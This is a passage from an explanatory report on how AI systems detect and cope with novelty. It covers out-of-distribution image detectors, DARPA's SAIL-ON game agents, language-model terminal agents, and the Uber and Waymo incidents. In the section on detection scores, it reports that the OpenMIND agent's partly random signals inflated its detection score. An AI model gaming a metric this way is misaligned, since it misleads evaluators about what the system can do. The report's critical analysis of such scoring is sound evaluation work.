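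| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 0.999 | 0.837 | 0.978 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.807 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| House numbers | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.957 |
| Textures | 0.822 | 0.773 | 0.863 |
| Places | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.826 |

Each of the three methods is best on at least one set. DOE has the highest average, 0.851 compared with 0.837 for plain outlier exposure. Without the house numbers, plain outlier exposure would have the highest average, 0.836 compared with 0.829 for DOE. Plain outlier exposure's almost perfect score on Tiny ImageNet probably reflects its training. Engineers commonly train it on outliers from a closely related collection, as Li and colleagues did, so the test images were similar to ones it had already seen.

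Detectors also tend to have more trouble with unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for an older method, OpenMax, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, OpenMax also accepted 23% of handwritten digits and 48% of photographs from CIFAR-100 as familiar. The paper's own method is competitive on average but not the best on every set, and the paper describes several rival methods as strongly biased towards particular datasets.

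Two image sets can differ in ways unrelated to their subjects, such as sharpness, cropping or file compression. A detector may pick up on those differences and score well without recognising new kinds of objects. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated improvement in detection scores to this problem. Taking the unfamiliar images from the same collection as the familiar ones can reduce it, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a benchmark from ImageNet's validation set.

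Researchers also have to decide which differences from the training data make an image unfamiliar. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays from one machine, then buys a new machine that produces slightly brighter images and begins to see patients with a disease that was absent from the training data. One detector flags every image from the new machine but misses the disease on images from the old one. This detector is perfect if the test counts images taken in changed conditions as unfamiliar, but useless if the test counts only new classes, because its flags on ordinary X-rays from the new machine are then false alarms and it still misses the disease on the old one.

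Both kinds of unfamiliar input come from a different source than the training data, so the definition of out-of-distribution doesn't determine which ones a detector should flag. Li and colleagues argue that when conditions change, users often want the classifier to give the right answer rather than a warning. Engineers design networks to ignore changes such as brightness or position, which makes those changes harder to detect because the network responds the same way with or without them.

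### Most alarms are false when strangers are rare

Even a detector that performs as well in use as in testing can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If 10 million images arrive and one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the detector will correctly flag about 950 images and wrongly flag about 500,000.

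| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1,000 | 950 |
| Familiar images | 9,999,000 | 499,950 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 500,900 |

Only 950 of the 500,900 alarms are correct, or about one in 530. If half of all inputs were unfamiliar, 95% of the detector's alarms would be correct. If one in 100 were unfamiliar, 16% would be. For half the alarms to be correct when one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the detector could wrongly flag only about one familiar image in 10,500, instead of one in 20.

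The AUROC cannot reveal this problem because it compares one familiar image with one unfamiliar image at a time, regardless of how common each kind is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and also reported a measure that depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. But about two-thirds of the images in their test with CIFAR-10 and photographs of scenes were unfamiliar, so even that measure described conditions few users will face. Detectors for unusual events in sensor readings have the same problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found test recordings in which more than half the data counted as anomalous, although the chance of an anomaly in most real settings is close to zero.

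An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. In the example, it raises the chance that an image is a stranger from one in 10,000 to one in 530, which may justify a small extra step, such as running a slower, more accurate program. If a second detector has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, an image that both flag has a 3.5% chance of being a stranger. A flag from a third such detector would raise this to 41%. But detectors trained on the same images are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and if all three always agreed, the second and third flags would add no information.

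## Game-playing agents when the rules change without warning

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses one action after another to pursue a goal. If the rules change partway through a series of games, the agent has to find out what changed and how to win under the new rules, whereas a detector only has to flag an unfamiliar image.

The largest attempt to test this ability came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. In February 2019, DARPA (2019) announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). AI systems had beaten the best human players at Go, but they adapted badly to the changing conditions that troops face. The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised earlier research in which the people who built a system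 also invented the novelties used to test it. SAIL-ON therefore paid some teams to build agents and others to change the games. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), work began in November 2019 and was due to continue until 2023.

DARPA counted a situation as novel if it violated an assumption, stated or unstated, about the agents in a game, their environment or how they interact. Novelty was therefore relative to what the agent and the developers who built it had assumed. The agents had to report a change when it happened and then cope with it, but they didn't have to predict it.

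### How a trial worked

The evaluators used familiar games, including Monopoly, the crafting game Polycraft, and Science Birds, a research copy of *Angry Birds* in which players destroy pigs by firing birds from a slingshot. They also used cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top from falling over.

In each trial, an agent played a series of normal games. At a point that its developers did not know, the evaluators changed something, and the change stayed until the end of the trial. Some trials had no change. The agent had to send a signal when it detected one, and it began every trial with its memory reset. The main measures were:

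- **Correct detection:** the share of trials in which the agent signalled after the change and never before it.
- **Delay:** the number of changed games up to and including the one in which it signalled, counting only correctly detected trials.
- **Performance after the change:** the share of all the changed games that it won.
- **Recovered performance:** the share that it won towards the end of the trial, once it had had time to adapt.

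*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly simulator and gives an example of how a trial might go. In ordinary Monopoly, players buy properties and charge rent to whoever lands on them. They can build houses, which raise the rent steeply, only after buying every property of one colour. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue. Suppose Boardwalk becomes lime green from game 10 of a 40-game trial onwards. No other property has that colour, so whoever buys Boardwalk can build on it immediately.

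Suppose the player is an agent like the one that Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues entered in SAIL-ON and described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). It compares the current game with a list of the colours, rents and other features it expects. At the start of game 10, it finds the new colour and signals a change, which gives a delay of 1. If it had also signalled by mistake in game 4, the whole trial would count as a failure to detect the change.

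The agent then has to take advantage of what it found. It considers each possible move, rules out those that risk bankruptcy, and chooses the one that leads to the most valuable position. Part of that value comes from the rent it could earn by completing a colour set:

value of a set = potential rent / 2^(properties in the set − properties owned)

Before the change, an agent that owned Boardwalk but not Park Place had one of the two blue properties, so it divided the potential rent by two. After the change, Boardwalk is the only property in its color group, so the agent divides by one. This makes it more likely to buy Boardwalk and build there, even though it has no programmed rule about lime green. An agent with the fixed rule "build on Boardwalk only after buying Park Place" would miss the opportunity. If the adaptive agent wins 22 of the 31 changed games, its performance after the change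 is 71%, and if those wins include nine of the last ten games, its recovered performance is 90%.

An agent can see a change of colour at once, but it needs repeated rolls to detect a biased die. If a die starts landing on six half the time, each roll provides 0.42 bits of evidence on average, and about 24 rolls are enough to raise the odds that the die has this bias rather than being fair a thousandfold. If the die lands on six one time in five, the same amount of evidence takes about 1,800 rolls.

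### Changes in the world, the observations and the agent

If Boardwalk and Park Place both turned lime green in a game of Monopoly, the best strategy would stay the same, so it is debatable whether an agent that ignored the change would have failed at anything. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory, written for SAIL-ON, that distinguishes the possible answers to this question.

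In cart-pole, the agent observes only four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Gravity, the pole's length and the strength of a push are also part of the world, but the agent cannot observe them directly. Boult and colleagues say that a state of the world is novel if

the smallest D(past state, new state) > δ

D measures how different two states are for the purposes of the task, δ is a chosen threshold, and the minimum runs over every state the agent has experienced. Observation novelty has the same definition, except that D compares only what the agent can observe. Agent novelty means that the agent itself classifies its input as new. The three can come apart:

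| New in the world? | New in the observations? | New to the agent? | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | The agent signals that a sideways force is acting on the cart |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | Gravity changes and the agent carries on as before |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | A second, hidden cart changes but never affects the first |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A transmission fault garbles a familiar scene |

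Only someone with full access to the simulation can tell which row applies. An evaluator who counts the hidden cart as a missed detection penalises the agent for something it could not have detected.

Boult and colleagues measure separately whether a novelty matters. They define regret as the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. To their surprise, a cart-pole agent that kept using the old values in its calculations did just as well under a wide range of changes to gravity or pole length, so an agent can fail to detect a real change without performing worse. A steady sideways force hurt performance much more, because it changes which way the agent should push.

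*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), another theoretical paper linked to SAIL-ON, divides the agent's job into four parts: performing the task, monitoring for anomalies, diagnosing their cause, and correcting knowledge that is now wrong. Langley suggested that agents would recover more easily from new kinds of object than from new ways for objects to interact. He also expected that changes affecting everything would do more harm at first than local ones, but would be easier to recover from because they produce more evidence.

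For testing, a SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels, from new objects to new sequences of events. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) notes that the teams also graded changes as easy, medium or hard.

### What the agents achieved

The Monopoly evaluators used three categories of change. Class changes add new kinds of object or action, attribute changes alter features such as rents, and representation changes rearrange the board or its colour sets. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues published results from an independent evaluation in which each trial had 100 games against three opponents with fixed strategies.

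| Change | Detected by their agent | Detected by best rival | Games won by their agent | Games won by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
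| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time, so hard class changes removed almost all of the agent's advantage. Some other changes increased its advantage, and it won 94% of games after medium attribute changes, perhaps because they created opportunities that its inflexible opponents missed. The evaluators' grades also predicted difficulty poorly, since the agent won more often after hard representation changes than after easy ones.

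This agent had an explicit model of the game, with a separate entry for each rent or die, so it could correct one entry without changing the others. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error over many games, would need retraining after even a simple rent change. When Kejriwal and Thomas wrote, two of the three teams that had entered the Monopoly evaluations did not use reinforcement learning. The published table does not identify the best rival's method, so we can't tell from it how much of the agent's lead came from having an explicit model.

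In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built one change to Science Birds for each of the eight levels and tested 47 people and 11 programs. Several of the programs used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the normal version of each task. After training, one version of the network stayed fixed, one kept learning in the ordinary way, and one had an extra component designed for adapting to novelty. The figures are the shares of tasks passed late in a trial.

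| Level | Change | People | Fixed network | Network that kept learning | Network with adaptive component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block in a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| Actions | An existing updraught gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
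| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Environments | Gravity is upside down | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Goals | The updraught now pushes down | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

The test conditions favoured the programs over the people. Each person had only four changed tasks per trial, while each program had 40, and the evaluators told the networks when the change had happened. Ordinary learning still helped very little over 40 tasks, which supports Langley's view that reinforcement learning needs too many repetitions to adapt to such changes.

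The adaptive component made a large difference, except where the network relied on its supplied aiming program, which it could not revise. The program calculated the bird's path assuming a slingshot on the left and normal gravity. When either assumption failed, the network kept using the program and passed almost nothing. People found both changes easy. Langley's prediction about changes like upside-down gravity, which affects everything and is obvious from the first shot, fits the people's results but not the networks'.

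Explicit knowledge alone did not help either. Datalab, a competition program with hand-written strategies for destroying pigs and structures, passed about 10% of the changed tasks on average, compared with 15% for the fixed network. Its rules were readable, but it could not correct them. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a system that combines an explicit model with a way to detect how the world has departed from it and repair the model to match.

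### Detection scores that reward guessing

People detected 96% of the changes in the game Science Birds, nearly always on the first changed task. The agent Datalab detected 45% and typically took about eight tasks to do so. A program that fired in random directions detected 55% of the changes to magnetic blocks, more than Datalab's 42%, but its average delay was 18 tasks.

If most trials contain a change, an agent can score well on correct detection without noticing the change. In the Monopoly example, 31 of the 40 games come after the change, so an agent that signals once, in a game chosen at random, is correct in 78% of such trials. An agent that always signals in the last game is correct in all of them. Both strategies produce long average delays, and their signals count as false alarms in trials without a change.

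*OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, describes a planning agent with a component that sent partly random signals in Science Birds. When the team removed this component, the agent raised fewer false alarms, but its correct-detection score also fell. They concluded that false alarms had helped the score because so many of the trials contained a change.

The same developers gave their agent last resorts for changes it could not identify. For example, if it saw no pigs but the game had not ended, it would shoot at anything. Such fallbacks allow for events that nobody named in advance, and they can work without any detection or diagnosis. The developers also found that some random variation in the agent's behaviour would have got it past certain obstacles.

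### Hidden from the agent, known to the evaluators

The Monopoly evaluators drew their changes from a hidden library of about 45 to 50. None of these could surprise the evaluators and, more seriously, the developers gradually learned what kinds of changes to expect.

Kejriwal and Thomas published a generator with many example changes, including extra dice and new colours. Between rounds, the organisers released a few of the changes they had used, to help teams improve. A developer could reasonably expect the next round to include more changes to dice, prices, colours and positions. The agent built by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tracked the number of dice, the number of sides on each, and the probability of each face. Its high scores on attribute changes therefore partly reflect its developers' foresight about the kind of change, as with a gray swan. It did much worse on hard class changes,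 for which it may have had no suitable tracked value to correct.

If the organisers released changes at random, a team could estimate the chance that the next change would be of a new kind. Suppose the team sorts 20 released changes into kinds, and two are each the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is then 2/20, or 10%.

DARPA had anticipated some of this and asked for novelties that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict. It preferred unpredictable generators to long lists of prepared situations. Boult and colleagues argue that a generator can't remove the limitation completely, because everything it can produce still belongs to a closed world. People also filter the results. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes a process in which they build and test each candidate, adjust it if necessary, and discard it if no adjustment works.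 Similarly, Gamage and colleagues made sure that every changed task had a solution. These checks make the scores easier to interpret, but they exclude changes that no agent could cope with, and such changes can happen in the real world.

In a stricter test, people who had never seen the earlier changes would write a new library of changes for the final round. If scores dropped sharply, that would suggest that developers had learned the old library's style.

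### Language models at the command line

More recent agents use language models to operate computers by typing commands. They rely on many assumptions, such as that they can save files in a particular folder. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGNI, a system built to find and break such assumptions.

AGNI starts with a successful attempt at a task by the language model GPT-5.5, identifies something the attempt depended on, and changes it. For example, it might make a folder read-only. The instructions and grading stay the same. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original solution now fails and GPT-5.5 still succeeds at least once. Unlike in SAIL-ON, the change is in place before the agent starts, so the agent has no normal games to compare it with. The expectation that the change violates comes from the model's training.

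Singh and colleagues tested seven models. These are their success rates on tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals:

| Model | Normal tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 62% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 93% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 29% |
| Grok-4.20 | 72% | 36% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 65% | 24% |

GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on normal tasks but much worse on changed ones, so performance on normal tasks doesn't reliably predict adaptability. GPT-5.5's score is probably too high, because AGNI discarded changes it failed on in every attempt. On two other collections, the average success rate fell from 64% to 38% and from 56% to 40%.

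To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, the researchers ran the tasks again and described the change in the instructions, without saying how to deal with it. They calculated

share recovered = (told − not told) / (normal − not told)

For instance, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% after an unannounced change and 81% when told about the change, then telling it recovers 70% of the loss. The actual average recovery was 72%. The rest of the loss came from the difficulty of the new conditions, even when the agent knew about them.

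Noticing the change was often easier than responding to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was unusual in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79% of attempts and revised its strategy in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated commands that had already failed. These figures depend on step labels from another AI judge based on GPT-5.5, but they match Langley's division between monitoring, diagnosis and repair.

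Training on changed tasks helps agents handle new ones. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 tasks. When all the training tasks were normal, it passed 11% of new changed tasks from Endless Terminals. When half were changed versions, it passed 29%, and when it also had to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising, it passed 38%. However, AGNI made the changes to both the training and test tasks, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the kinds of change it makes. On a second collection of tasks, also changed by AGNI, training on changed tasks raised the success rate only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

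## Self-driving cars in situations their designers did not foresee

A self-driving car may have only a few seconds and one attempt to respond to an unexpected event, whereas a language model whose command fails can usually try another. The car's software relies on its designers' assumptions about how other road users behave, and on a fallback for when those assumptions fail. Official records of two incidents, in Arizona in 2018 and San Francisco in 2025, show which assumptions failed. Both incidents became well known because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen.

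### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a human operator at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

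The software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and there was no crosswalk where the woman was walking.

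| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
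| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

Whenever the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. A person walking at a normal pace of 1.4 metres per second covers almost six metres between the first row of the table and the 1.5-second mark. A program that kept the earlier positions could have detected steady movement towards the car's lane. Uber's software instead predicted that the object would stay still or travel alongside the car.

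The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before the impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 22 metres away, but stopping from 43 miles per hour at the software's braking limit takes about 27 metres. Uber had also programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator in the meantime. The software gave her no warning during that second. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

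This software's main failure was lacking a category for what it detected, rather than failing to detect it. It tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian, although it had a class for pedestrians. It also had no built-in assumption that people might cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

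The label "other" let the software flag an object as "none of these", which an ordinary image classifier cannot do. But the flag did not make the car more cautious, because the designers had set the software to predict that an unidentified object would stay where it was.

Uber knew to expect crossings like this one but had left them out of its software. Its operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of them simulating jaywalkers, and told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that people crossing between intersections "should be an anticipated safety risk". Similarly, people knew about the eclipse but had left it out of the solar program.

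After the Tempe crash, Uber made crossing away from a crosswalk a possible goal, kept each object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. In a later simulation of the crash, newer software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes work for that crash, but little evidence of how the software would handle other behaviour its designers did not foresee, because Uber had already added the possibility that was missing.

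### Dark traffic lights across San Francisco

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

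The cars had a rule for dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

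Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's public utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and the remote workers fell behind. A car that requests confirmation waits for an answer, so some cars stood still at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

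Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

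A made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 829 cars each have a 1% chance per minute of asking for help, and ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. On average, about eight requests arrive per minute, and the workers can handle 20. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute in 7,000, so ten workers seem to be more than enough.

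If a blackout raises each moving car's chance of requesting help to 5% per minute, about 41 requests arrive per minute at first, roughly twice the 20 that the workers can answer. The backlog grows until only 400 cars are still moving, when new requests fall to 20 per minute. The other 429 cars are stuck, each for about 21 minutes. Doubling the number of workers or halving the number of requests would leave only a few dozen cars waiting. A small outage might therefore cause no visible delay, even if a larger one would stop half the fleet.

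The blackout also strained Waymo's other safeguards. It cut power at some of the company's own facilities, which led Waymo to begin recalling cars by about 3 pm. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews was also overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's 911 operators were receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. A stopped Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

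Waymo had foreseen dark signals, cars unsure how to proceed and calls from emergency crews, but had not prepared for so many of them at once. In its first account, Waymo said it was refining the confirmation checks "to match our current scale", which suggests that the checks had not kept up with the fleet's growth. In testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director mentioned the software's cautious approach to intersections where every signal is dark as another factor. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

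Waymo called the event a novel challenge, but the company has an interest in describing it that way. San Francisco's agencies replied that everyone knows there will be widespread power cuts and earthquakes, whether or not companies call them "edge cases". They also pointed to a smaller warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency called Waymo's hotline five times and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company. Waymo had not planned for so many requests at once in December, but the city's emergency planners expected this kind of event.

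Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and need fewer confirmations. In the example above, this would lower the 5%. But both changes are specific to traffic signals, and an earthquake could also block roads and cut the phone network. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

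### Looking for rare situations in advance

The simplest way to prepare for unusual situations, such as jaywalkers, stopped school buses and dead traffic lights, is to keep a catalogue of them and check the software against each one. A catalogue helps only if engineers apply it to the right part of the system. Uber included jaywalkers in its operators' training but not in its software's assumptions. Waymo's list included dead traffic lights, but the entry described one car at one intersection.

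Developers can add to a catalogue by log mining, which means searching the records of past drives. Uber's operators used a tablet to tag odd events outside the car and odd behaviour by the software, and its engineers regularly reviewed recorded video. This method depends on a person noticing something. A program can instead search for moments when the driving software's predictions were wrong, which makes the software the reference observer. In Uber's records, such a search could have looked for objects whose class kept changing, or for people who walked into a lane the software had not predicted they would enter, without anyone having to think of jaywalking first.

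Driving logs contain only situations the cars have already encountered. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company's cars drive over four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles about twice a year, and one that occurs once in a billion miles about once every five years. These averages assume the situations are spread evenly, but encounters with dark traffic signals are clustered, because a single fire can produce thousands of them in a day.

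Developers generate rare situations rather than wait for them to occur. A simulator can replay a recorded scene with changes. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk, with different speeds and angles, to test the factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber had switched off. The braking prevented the collision in 17 versions and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. More recently, developers have begun using world models, AI systems that learn from recordings how scenes look and change and can then generate new scenes. Waymo introduced one in 2026 to create driving scenes for testing its software.

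Generated scenes can show how the software responds to situations too rare or dangerous to stage, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Suppose a generator randomly combines people, objects they might push, places to cross and lighting conditions. It might produce a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road between intersections, even if no engineer had thought of that combination. If the simulated car hits the person, the test has found a gap in the assumptions behind the software.

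But like the programs that generate rule changes for games, a scene generator can only produce what its design and training data allow. It may also misrepresent the situation being tested. For example, a model trained mostly on scenes with working traffic lights may inaccurately simulate how human drivers behave when the lights fail. And as with simulated storms, the number of generated scenes does not show how often such scenes occur on real roads.

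A test also needs a definition of failure. If a simulated Waymo stopped at an unlit traffic light, asked for confirmation, got it after ten seconds and drove on, most graders would pass it. They could repeat the test at thousands of intersections without finding the problem that stopped the fleet in December, because it was in the queue for human help. To find it, they would have to simulate hundreds of cars together with the remote workers, the hotline and the depots, and they would first have to realise that these belong in the simulation.

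### Stopping and calling for help

Since no catalogue is complete, self-driving cars also need a response that works without identifying the problem. Usually the car stops, asks a human for advice, or does both. Like spare generating capacity in the solar example, this allows for events that nobody has listed.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's office surveyed seven American self-driving car companies, all of which use remote workers. The workers generally give advice instead of steering, and the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Several companies said their cars are designed to pull over if they lose contact with the remote workers. That assumes the car can find a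 safe place to stop on its own, which may be difficult in the situation that made it request help.

The two incidents show opposite ways for a human fallback to fail. Uber worried that its software would brake for imaginary dangers, so it made the software wait for an operator, who was looking away. Waymo's cars readily sent requests for help, but there were too few people to answer them. A car that rarely requests help will sometimes make mistakes it does not detect. If it sends requests often, most will concern harmless situations, just as most alarms from an image detector are false when unfamiliar images are rare. Those requests occupy workers whom another car may need urgently.

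In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their workers intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot repeat the backlog calculation with real numbers.

Stopping is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred stopped cars can block ambulances, buses and each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis during the blackout. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the company's system treats each car as independent.

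Cars that share software or a network can also stop together when there is no disaster around them. Gioino (2026) reported that more than a hundred robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July holiday because they had run out of charge. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped in either case.

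San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in joint exercises with the city. Each exercise has to start from a named disaster, but some of its measurements also apply to other disasters. If the organisers disable 200 cars and time how long the company takes to answer the hotline and clear a route for an ambulance, the result is useful whether the next disruption comes from an earthquake, a software fault or something nobody foresaw.

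## Language and video models tested on improbable and impossible events

An emergency exercise shows how a company copes with a surprise, but not what anyone expected beforehand. Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists show them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or never reappears. If babies look longer when the ball never reappears, they probably expected it to go on existing.

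AI researchers now use this violation-of-expectation method on video and language models. They present a possible and an impossible version of an event and compare how surprising each is to the model. The model is the reference observer, and the test measures whether it can detect the impossible event once it has happened, not whether it can forecast it.

### Reading surprise from a model

Looking time is an imperfect measure because a baby may simply prefer one picture to the other. Psychologists reduce this problem by first showing ordinary versions of the scene until its general features are familiar. Researchers can't measure looking time in a program, so they use one of three substitutes.

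For models that predict video, the substitute is prediction error. V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, uses one neural network to turn stretches of video into lists of features and another to predict the features of later frames from those of earlier ones. The surprise is the average gap between prediction and reality:

surprise = average of |predicted feature − actual feature|

This is an observation-mismatch measure because it reduces the model's expectations to a single guess. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind it, that a model whose predictions capture real physics will have lower surprise on plausible videos than on implausible ones.

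For language models, researchers can calculate the surprisal of a word or sentence directly. It is unclear how to apply the prediction-error method to models that generate video from written descriptions, so *LikePhys* (2025) similarly compares likelihoods. The third substitute for that method is a verbal rating, in which researchers ask a model whether what it saw or read was plausible.

Surprise can also be useful outside a test. *SPIKE-RL* (2025) uses Bayesian surprise to choose which frames a model should examine when it answers questions about a video.

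### Balls that pass through bricks

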